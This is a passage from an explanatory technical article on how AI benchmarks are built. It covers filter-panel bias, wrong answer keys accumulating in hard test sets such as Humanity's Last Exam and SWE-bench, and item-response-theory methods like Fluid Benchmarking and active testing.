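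Models that other developers had built from Llama-2 did less well. When Li added 79 descendants of the panel models, 36 pairs of models changed order by more than chance would explain. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. None of these descendants had a vote on the panel, but they were built from a model line that held half of the votes.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain this. Li compared the kept questions with other subsets with the same mix of subjects, estimated difficulty and correct answer letters. Of 770 pairs, each matching a Llama-2-7b descendant with an outside model, 315 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets.

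This is good evidence that something about the kept questions disadvantaged Llama-2 models, but it doesn't prove that the panel was the cause. The panel's votes are not available, and the builders also removed questions in a later review, so nobody outside the project can tell which step removed a given question. The matched subsets were also slightly easier than the kept questions. The panel is still the most likely cause, because the changes were concentrated in the Llama-2 line.

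The results for BigCodeBench-Hard are more reassuring. Its builders kept tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved and that met other criteria. Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order between the full benchmark and the hard set. With random subsets of the same size, 615 to 975 pairs changed order, so the hard set's small size is enough to explain the changes without any bias from the panel.

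### Builders who checked their own filters

A filter can also favour the models used in it. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. One request is for ways to make uninsured foreign patients pay before treatment. The builders started with 3,350 requests and kept the 1,935 that were refused by at least two of five models, which were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen.

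Refusing is the right response here, so this rule keeps questions that the filter models handle well. Li's argument then applies in reverse, and a model's own vote can't lower its score on the answers used for filtering. However, Liu and colleagues turned the requests into longer conversations designed to wear down a model's resistance, and scored the replies to those instead, from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Any advantage for the filter models therefore had to carry over from the original requests to the longer conversations.

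Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model they used both as a filter and in the final comparison. It scored 9.06, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which they had not used as a filter. This is weak evidence against an advantage, because Opus may be safer by enough to hide a small advantage for Sonnet.

They also compared the five families with Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, three models from outside those families. The outside models averaged 6.17, compared with 8.81 for Claude, 8.75 for GPT, 6.27 for Qwen, 5.66 for Gemini and 5.62 for DeepSeek. If being in the filter gave every family a large advantage, all five should have done better than the outside models, but Qwen scored about the same and Gemini and DeepSeek scored lower. The filter could still have given a small advantage, or one that varied between families.

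Three outside models are too few for the statistical tests to resolve this. One test found no significant difference between the 15 models from the filter families and the three outside models (p = 0.30), but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points, which is compatible with almost no difference or a very large one. Even a clear difference would not show that the filter caused it, because Claude and GPT models may simply refuse more reliably.

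The last check was whether models scored differently on conversations written by a model from their own family. After adjustment for model quality and question difficulty, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. These results are useful evidence against an advantage from familiar writing, but the check did not test the filter.

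A more direct test would be to replace one family's vote with an outside model's, filter the 3,350 requests again and see whether that family's score changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a remaining bias, and they recommend that future builders use people or independent models to check the questions.

Chou and colleagues tried to offset one bias with another in AutoCodeBench. They used DeepSeek models to write the programming problems and check their quality. This might favour other DeepSeek models, so they also used a small DeepSeek model to filter out easy problems, expecting the filter to put the family at a disadvantage. They then scored five models before and after the filter on a sample of 3,600 problems.

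| Model | Before the filter | After the filter | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | −20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | −21.4 |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | −18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | −22.8 |

Both DeepSeek models' scores fell more than those of o3 and Gemini, as the builders had expected, but Qwen's fell the most. The ranking changed only in that DeepSeek-V3, which had led o3 by 0.7 points, fell behind it. Chou and colleagues concluded that their process might still favour DeepSeek models slightly. Their figures don't show that the two biases cancelled out, and there was no particular reason to expect them to be the same size.

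### What the remedies fix and what they leave

Kiela and colleagues wanted to mix different kinds of model, with several copies of each. They began a fourth round of Adversarial NLI with two kinds. Bartolo and colleagues also suggested combining several models, after seeing how much their results changed with retraining.

Building a test with several copies of the same model protects it from the quirks of one training run, but not from weaknesses that the copies share. This is why the RoBERTa models still scored below chance on their own rounds. Mixing different kinds of model spreads the disadvantage more evenly. In the worked example, a builder could keep all 300 questions that A or B failed. Each model would then score 33%, correctly showing that the two are equal.

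Model C would still be ahead of both. If its mistakes are unrelated to A's and B's, it scores 70% on the 300 questions, even though it is the weakest of the three on the full pool. A mixed group of in-the-loop models therefore makes comparisons fairer among its members, but not between them and other models. Phang and colleagues think combining filters might also make rankings more stable, but they did not test this and warn that it would take far more resources to run.

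A larger panel reduces the effect of each vote. Li's BigCodeBench results imply a loss of about 1.6 points on a panel of 22, the number of models used to build ProactiveBench. This is only a rough guide because the loss on MMLU was larger and shrank more slowly. Adding more models from lines already on the panel does little about the weaknesses they share. Choosing models from many different lines reduces the disadvantage of any one line, but Li did not test whether a more varied panel produces a more accurate ranking.

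Builders can avoid the problem of a model's own vote by scoring only models that were not on the panel. Li describes a study by Zheng and Yang that used the models of half the developers to choose the questions and scored the models of the other half. It is still unclear how much disadvantage remains for models related to a panel member but made by a different developer.

The practical drawback of this remedy is that builders who want a hard test usually filter with the best models available, and those are often the models readers most want to compare. A builder could split the models into two groups and use each group to choose questions for the other. But the two groups would then answer different questions, so their scores would not be directly comparable.

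The problem matters less as a benchmark ages, because most of the models tested on it will have come out after it was built. The results for Llama-2's descendants suggest that later models can still inherit a disadvantage. But a test built against several developers' models from 2024 is probably fairer for comparing models from 2026 than for comparing the 2024 models themselves.

If builders include panel members in their results, they should at least rerun those models. In the coin-flip example, rerunning A raises its score from 0% to 25% and halves its deficit. Phang and colleagues also advise against using the filter models to measure a test's difficulty. Outside models give a better estimate, and testing many of them makes it easier to notice when the test is unusually hard for only one family.

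Naming the panel lets readers see which comparisons to distrust, though it does not change any scores. Li recommends that builders publish the panel members and the model lines they come from, the filtering rule and how it treats ties, and each model's result on every question. They should also list panel members separately and state whether the scores come from the same answers used to select the questions. If the scores do come from those answers, a member's own vote can only have lowered its score on a test that keeps the questions models got wrong. A member that beats an outside model has therefore done so despite a handicap, but a member's narrow loss is hard to interpret.

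The question-by-question results are the most useful part of this list. Anyone who has them can remove a model from the panel, filter the original questions again and measure how much that model's score changes. Li could do this for BigCodeBench and MMLU because other people had archived thousands of individual answers. This was impossible for MMLU-Pro's actual panel, and it remains uncertain why Llama-2's descendants fell behind.

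## Why wrong answer keys collect in hard sets

Label errors can also make a hard test unfair to every model. A label error is an item whose reference answer is wrong or whose question has no single right answer. Every large benchmark probably contains a few. Selecting items that models seem to get wrong raises the proportion of label errors, because a correct answer that doesn't match a wrong answer key looks like a model failure.

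### How the share of bad items grows

Suppose a builder has 10,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and 3% of the labels are wrong. A classifier misjudges 30% of the reviews, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. It correctly classifies 210 of the 300 mislabelled reviews, but these look like model errors because its answers disagree with the labels. On the other 90, its wrong answers match the wrong labels, so nobody notices. It also misjudges 2,910 of the 9,700 correctly labelled reviews. The builder therefore finds 3,120 apparent failures, and 210 of them, about 7%, are label errors.

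In general, if the model's error rate is e and the share of wrong labels is d:

share of disagreements that are label errors = d(1 − e) ÷ (d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e)

In the table, d stays at 3% while the model improves. The last column adds a human checker who passes 20% of the bad items and 95% of the good ones.

| Model's error rate | Apparent failures | Label errors among them | Share | Share after one check |
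|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,120 | 210 | 7% | 1% |
| 10% | 1,240 | 270 | 22% | 6% |
| 5% | 770 | 285 | 37% | 11% |
| 2% | 488 | 294 | 60% | 24% |
| 1% | 394 | 297 | 75% | 39% |

The labels are as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one, but a better model makes fewer real mistakes, so the same labelling mistakes make up a larger share of the questions that are left. The same checker also achieves less as models improve. With the 2% model, a second checker of equal skill would cut the share of wrong labels from 24% to about 6%, but only if the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated. If they get the same questions wrong, the second check adds little.

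A builder who knows how often the checker is wrong can work backwards from the pass rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for people who judge model answers, and it works equally well for people who judge test items:

true share of good items = (pass rate − share of bad items passed) ÷ (share of good items passed − share of bad items passed)

With the 2% model, the checker passes about 243 of the 488 apparent failures, or 49.8%. The formula gives (0.498 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or about 40%, which matches the true share of real model errors, 194 of 488. The builder could estimate the checker's two rates by mixing in items whose keys are already known to be right or wrong.

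Difficult items confuse both models and people, so their mistakes are not independent, and these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. The problem is slightly worse than the table suggests for questions with many possible answers, because a model that gets such a question wrong will seldom give the same wrong answer as the key. Almost every item with a wrong key therefore ends up among the apparent failures.

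Filtering an old pool of questions also carries its mistakes into the new test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many generated variants of a question.

Someone writing questions against a live model gets no warning when their own answer is wrong, because the model's correct reply looks like the failure they wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam was a separate question and 5% had a wrong answer key. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would have counted as model failures, and they would have made up about 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers.

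### A programming test where most failures were suspect

OpenAI encountered this effect in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which a model's code must pass hidden tests. The company had created this version to remove impossible tasks from an older benchmark. When progress slowed, it audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining 19%.

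SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark meant to replace it, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models solved 80.3% of the public tasks, so even if they solved every sound one, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

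### Labelling mistakes and real disagreement

Phang and colleagues also found that, in MultiNLI and SNLI, the stronger the filter model, the less crowd workers had agreed on the labels of the items that remained. Five workers had labelled each validation item, and the datasets' creators had kept an item only if at least three of them agreed. The smaller size of some filtered sets doesn't explain the trend, because the number of remaining items did not fall steadily as the filters got stronger. Workers had agreed strongly on the items that AFLite removed in its first pass, whichever model was the filter.

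Low agreement can mean that a worker made a careless mistake on a hard item, that the majority label is wrong, or that careful people read the item differently. Phang and colleagues could not tell these cases apart. The distinction matters because choosing a better single label can fix a mistake but not a real disagreement.

Given the sentence "A man holds a guitar on a stage," some readers will judge that the statement "A musician is performing" follows, and others will object that the man might be tidying up. If 60% of people take the first view and 40% the second, a builder who asks five people at random and uses the majority answer will record the minority view 32% of the time. On many such items, a model that always gave the more popular answer would score only about 68%. A model that matched the key on the other 32% would be matching the results of chance in who was asked.

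Accuracy against the majority label also treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. That does little harm when split votes are rare, but a strong filter makes them common. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. In the guitar example, a model that gave 60% probability to "follows" would match the human answers exactly. They add that combining filters would not solve the problem, because all their filters favoured low-agreement items.

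A spread of opinions is less useful for a science exam, where one expert may know something the others don't. But science questions can also have more than one acceptable answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about metal fatigue from Humanity's Last Exam that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model that assumes one million is marked wrong even if its physics is correct.

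### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The exam's original reviewers were not expected to verify every solution in full. They spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used a literature-searching agent called Crow and independent experts to examine 321 questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the reference answers, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points. Research supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

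The reference answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that in theory it is a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. FutureHouse blamed the rule that models had to get each question wrong, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

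The margin of 3.7 points doesn't account for the chance that Crow or the experts misread the literature. A conflict with a published paper also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since the paper could be wrong instead.

The exam's organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before release, they had recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve 200 questions. They used the results to find and fix common types of imprecise question, then repeated the exercise on a new sample of 200. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam, which they consider normal for a benchmark. With a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points.

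The organisers' own review found disagreement on about 18% of biology, chemistry and health questions. When they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented, the figure rose to 25%, so the counting rule may explain more than half of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The organisers also said some outside reviewers had looked for support for an open-ended answer when the question only asked for the most plausible of the listed options.

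In a close, independent review of 99 text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning, Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer incorrect or physically impossible in 16. That share is similar to the organisers' overall estimate.

Errors at this rate mattered little when the exam was new. GPT-4o missed 97.3% of the questions at the exam's launch. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong and models never match them, those errors account for about 16% of its failures. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 missed only 41% without tools, and the same errors would account for about 38% of its failures. Both figures are probably too high because not all disputed answers are wrong, but the share still rises as models miss fewer questions.

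### The revised exam from Alibaba

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions. Its February 2026 release left 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. The share of sound questions is higher than the 27% left unchanged, because many revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Many questions in engineering and the humanities are marked uncertain because the team could not determine whether they were correct, not because it found a fault.

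Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution separately. Several models also attempted every question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the evidence. When a question seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and in-house experts chose the final version.

The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or reference answer had changed.

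| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
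| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues put the overall gain at 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. The revision broke one tie but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the revision changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of those changes only repaired notation, so the share of questions with wrong answer keys is probably lower.

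Errors in the exam also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, the typical gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after the revision, because the model had often been sure of answers that were wrong under the original key but right under the revised one.

All seven models scored higher on the changed questions than on the revised exam as a whole. This is expected, since a fairly easy question can get into a hard test if its answer key is wrong, and it becomes easy again once someone corrects the key.

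But the way the team worked could produce the same pattern. The team belongs to Alibaba, includes developers of the company's Qwen models, and used models at both stages. One model that proposed corrections received earlier model answers along with the question. If those answers influenced the experts, some "corrections" may have replaced a right answer with a popular wrong one. Zhai and colleagues say that models supplied only supporting evidence and that experts made the decisions. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than the average of 9.0, so there is no sign that the process favoured Alibaba's own model. It could still have favoured answers that many models share. Experts who had not seen any model's answers could help settle this by solving a sample of the changed questions.

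### How to check a hard test

The best way to check a reference answer is for a qualified person to solve the question without seeing that answer. Reading a proposed solution is quicker, but a plausible argument can lead the reader to a wrong conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues showed that a supplied answer can strongly sway models acting as checkers. They had seven models look for errors in worked physics solutions, and changed only the answer they presented as correct.

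When a false answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When a false answer contradicted a flawless solution, they reported an error 58 points more often, and they placed most of these additional errors at a step in the middle of the reasoning. A model that checks a question against a wrong key may therefore report an error that doesn't exist in a correct solution.

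Several people should solve each question, because a single dissenter is often mistaken. In the organisers' review of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer sometimes confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, so a majority vote would not always have upheld it. When solvers disagree, an expert should hear their reasons, and the question's author should have a chance to reply.

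Auditing only the questions that models fail will miss errors in the answer key that the models share. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of a test in which models turn questions into database queries. Experts ran each reference query without knowing why it was in their sample, which included both suspicious items and 40 drawn at random from 305 questions on which an automatic check had never rejected any of four models' answers. Three of those 40 reference queries (7.5%) were defective, though with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 20.4%. Correcting only the items that models fail will raise their scores while leaving in place other errors that make those scores too high.

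Checking has to continue after release, since thousands of users will find mistakes that a few reviewers missed. The Humanity's Last Exam team has announced HLE-Rolling, a version it plans to keep correcting and extending. Anyone who quotes a score then needs to name the version, because the average gain of nine points between the original and revised exams would otherwise look like progress by the models.

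### When strict checking removes good questions

Throwing out every disputed question would remove most of the bad ones, but also many valid hard ones. Suppose a question stays only if three experts independently confirm its answer. A straightforward question that 98% of experts would confirm has a 94% chance of staying, while a valid but difficult one that only 60% would confirm has a 22% chance. The test would have fewer bad questions but be much easier, and its builders might not realise how much easier they had made it.

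Zhai and colleagues chose not to certify questions they had doubts about. They argue that a flawed question distorts comparisons between models, while leaving out a valid one mainly reduces coverage. That would be right if the excluded questions resembled the rest, but questions that are hard to verify tend to be unusual. The organisers included questions based on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience because the answers are not in the literature. Keeping only questions whose answers published papers support would remove these and favour models that are good at looking things up.

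One of the Alibaba team's corrections may illustrate this risk. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics processors can round numbers differently in the two steps. The team changed it to always, as the theory implies. If the contributor wanted to test experience with real hardware, this change made a hard question easy. Clearer wording could have kept the original answer.

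Keeping disputed questions in a separate group avoids some of this loss. The Alibaba team did this with its 689 uncertain questions and recorded the kind of expertise each one needs. Testers can then report scores with and without that group. If including it changes which of two models scores higher, the comparison depends on answers that experts have not yet settled.

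## Choosing the questions that best separate models

To compare two models, testers need questions that the stronger one will probably solve and the weaker one will probably fail. A question that every model fails is hard, but it doesn't help them see which model is better. Neither does a question that every model solves, as *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) pointed out.

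Dropping the uninformative questions after the models have answered them adds no evidence, just as picking out the hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 added none. Li describes a study of SWE-bench Verified in which statistical tests could not separate any neighbouring pair among the top 30 submissions. Rescoring them on the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved spread the scores out and swapped three neighbouring pairs, but the tests still could not separate any neighbouring pair.

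Selecting questions saves work only if testers do it before running the models or paying for labels, so they have to predict how informative each question will be.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to make that prediction. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

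Here t is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

Suppose two models have abilities of 1.0 and 1.5. On a question with difficulty 1.25 and discrimination 2, their chances of answering correctly are 38% and 62%. If the question were two units easier, their chances would be 97% and 99%. If it were two units harder, they would be 1% and 3%.

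The amount that one answer tells us about a model's ability is the question's information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The last column of this table shows how many questions of each kind a tester would need for a standard error of 0.2.

| Question | Discrimination | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Questions needed |
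|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty matches ability | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 25 |
| Difficulty matches ability | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 | 400 |
| Two units too easy | 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 354 |
| Two units too hard | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 354 |

A saturated benchmark consists mostly of questions like those in the third row. A strong adversarial filter replaces them with questions like those in the fourth row, which are no better for comparing the current models.

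To estimate these numbers, researchers start with a table of which models answered which questions correctly. They then use a program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table.

### Weighting the questions on a leaderboard

*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) applied this theory to the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The data were about 1.9 million answers, from 161 models on 11,873 questions.

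On an ordinary leaderboard, every question counts equally. Under the two-parameter formula, if all models answer the same questions, a model's estimated ability depends only on the total discrimination of the questions it got right. A correct answer to a question with discrimination 2 counts four times as much as one to a question with discrimination 0.5. A question's difficulty doesn't change its weight, although it does affect the estimate when models answer different questions.

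To test whether this gives more reliable rankings, Rodriguez and colleagues drew separate samples of questions and checked how well the resulting rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy, especially when the samples were small. With all the questions, the advantage disappeared. The correlation between rankings on the leaderboard's development and test sets was 0.950 for ability and 0.953 for accuracy. Weighting seems to help mainly when testers can use only a few questions.

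They also tried several ways to choose which questions to label first for a new group of models. With few questions, choosing the hardest ones gave worse rankings than choosing at random. Choosing by discrimination, by information, or by discrimination and difficulty together gave better rankings than choosing at random.

Discrimination can also be negative, meaning weaker models do better on the question than stronger ones. If a is −1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has a 27% chance of matching the reference answer, while a model one unit below has a 73% chance. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern, because stronger models are more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong.

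The question with the most negative discrimination score on the SQuAD leaderboard was "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?" A negative score means that better models were more likely to be marked wrong. The reference answer was "demand for higher quality housing", but the passage describes a fall in the number of good rental homes, not in the demand for them. About 47% of the models matched the reference answer. The better models may have recognised that the question had no answer.

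Rodriguez and colleagues then inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups. Questions with negative discrimination were much more likely to be flawed or wrong than those with the highest discrimination. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because each group was small and the three people judging the questions agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement). A valid question can also have negative discrimination if it triggers a mistake that stronger models make more often. Negative discrimination is therefore a good reason to check a question, but not to delete it automatically.

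Some questions have faults that keep every model from answering correctly. To account for these, Rodriguez and colleagues added a third number, feasibility, which caps the chance of a correct answer however able the model is. One question asked for two examples of types of Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer. The passage names six types, but the answer key listed only two. No model matched the key exactly, and the question's estimated feasibility was zero. Someone still has to read such a question to tell whether it is faulty or just very hard.

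### Fluid Benchmarking: a different test for each model

The most informative questions for a weak model are too easy for a strong one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, therefore gave each model its own set of questions, as computerised exams do for students. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, works as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the answers of past models. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, with a separate ability scale for each benchmark.
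2. Give the new model a first question, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate its ability from its answers so far.
4. Calculate how informative each remaining question would be at that ability, and ask the most informative one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has answered a set number of questions or the ability estimate is precise enough. Report the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct.

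Suppose the current ability estimate is 0 and three questions remain. The first has difficulty 0.2 and discrimination 2, so its information is 0.96. The second has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, so its information is 0.25. The third has the highest discrimination, 2.5, but its difficulty is 3, so its information is less than 0.01. The method selects the first question. If the model gets it right, the ability estimate goes up and the next question will usually be harder.

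Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models, using between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each model's training. They estimated the question parameters from 102 other models, none of them related to the six. This also avoids the disadvantage that models can have when they belong to the panel used to build a test.

Validity here means how well a model's result on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests a similar skill. The rank error in the table is the average number of places by which the prediction was off. Fluctuation is the sum of the sizes of a score's changes between successive points in training, divided by its overall change from start to finish. Lower values are better for both rank error and fluctuation.

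| | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error: random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank error: random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank error: Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation: random questions, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Fluctuation: random questions, estimated ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
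| Fluctuation: Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 50 questions per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking predicted ranks slightly better than accuracy did with 500 random questions. On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues report that it used a fiftieth as many questions as random sampling and still had higher validity and lower variance. Comparing the rows shows that most of the improvement in rank error comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, while most of the drop in fluctuation comes from choosing questions to suit the model.

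The fluctuation figures probably exaggerate the benefit. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a fluctuation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random questions, even though more questions should reduce noise. This is probably because the measure divides by the overall change in score, so small movements produce a large figure when a model barely improves during training. With 100 questions, Fluid Benchmarking reduced fluctuation from 49.7 to 6.3 on MMLU but only from 3.8 to 2.0 on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag reduction is probably more typical of benchmarks on which models clearly improve during training.

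Earlier researchers had doubted that item response theory was useful here, because two methods based on it, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, made scores fluctuate more from one point in training to the next. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem, with tinyBenchmarks showing a fluctuation of 30.5 on 100 questions, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on random questions. But tinyBenchmarks and metabench give every model the same questions. The results for Fluid Benchmarking suggest that the theory works much better when the questions also match the model's ability.

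Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most label errors, whereas adversarial selection accumulates them. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while 100 questions chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01. The method rarely picks mislabelled questions because they tend to have low discrimination, and a question's information depends on the square of its discrimination.

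The number of questions needed depends on the model. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. OLMo1-7B, a small open model, needed about 20 HellaSwag questions early in training and more than 80 halfway through.

In these experiments, each answer was either right or wrong. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing of language models to continuous scores, which suit tasks such as translation, where an answer can be partly right.

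### Active testing: choosing what to label

Fluid Benchmarking assumes that the questions already have reference answers. Often inputs are plentiful but labeling them is expensive, as when an expert has to read each case. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to choose which inputs to label to estimate one model's average performance on a whole pool.

The method uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the right answers. It is more likely to select inputs where the surrogate's predictions suggest the tested model will do badly. This alone would make the tested model look worse than it is, so the method weights each result to correct for the uneven chances of selection.

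Suppose a film-review classifier is wrong on 39 of 1,000 reviews, or 3.9%, but nobody knows this yet. The surrogate marks 100 reviews as risky and the other 900 as safe. The testers can label only 100 reviews, and each one they pick is equally likely to come from the risky group or the safe group.

| | Risky reviews | Safe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 100 | 900 |
| Classifier's errors in the pool | 30 | 9 |
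| Expected number labelled | 50 | 50 |
| Expected errors among those labelled | 15 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each result | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Expected weighted errors | 3.0 | 0.9 |

Without weights, the testers would find 15.5 errors per 100 labels on average, greatly overestimating the error rate. A risky review is five times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random sample, so its weight is 1/5. A safe review is 5/9 as likely to be chosen, so its weight is 9/5. With these weights, the errors average 3.9 per 100 labels, which is the true rate.

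The weighted estimate is also more precise, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 100 randomly sampled labels. The testers would need roughly 180 randomly sampled labels to match that precision.

The exact weight in Kossen and colleagues' method also allows for the fact that nobody labels the same input twice:

weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

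N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, m is the position of this label in the sequence, and q is the chance of selecting this input at that step. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, the weight is close to 1 ÷ (N × q), the rule used in the example.

The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, as long as every input that could affect the result has some chance of selection. A good surrogate makes the estimate more precise. If the chance of selection were exactly proportional to the tested model's loss (its penalty for a wrong or unlikely answer), a single label would be enough. Each input's weight would be inversely proportional to its loss, so every possible draw would give the same, correct average. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the labels in advance.

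Adversarial filtering also favours inputs on which a model does badly, but its scores can't be corrected in the same way. The correction weights each item by one divided by its chance of selection, which is undefined for the dropped items because their chance is zero. Li similarly points out that when a benchmark is built with fixed rules, no reweighting of the kept items can recover the excluded ones. Kossen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every input a minimum chance of selection. A benchmark builder could similarly keep a random one in 50 of the easy items and give each a weight of 50.

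In Kossen and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The surrogate worked best when it differed from the tested model. When they used a neural network's own uncertainty to choose the inputs, the estimates were sometimes worse than with random sampling, because this method rarely selects mistakes the network is confident in. *Beat the Machine* had tried to solve the same problem by paying people to find such mistakes.

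### Active testing of language models

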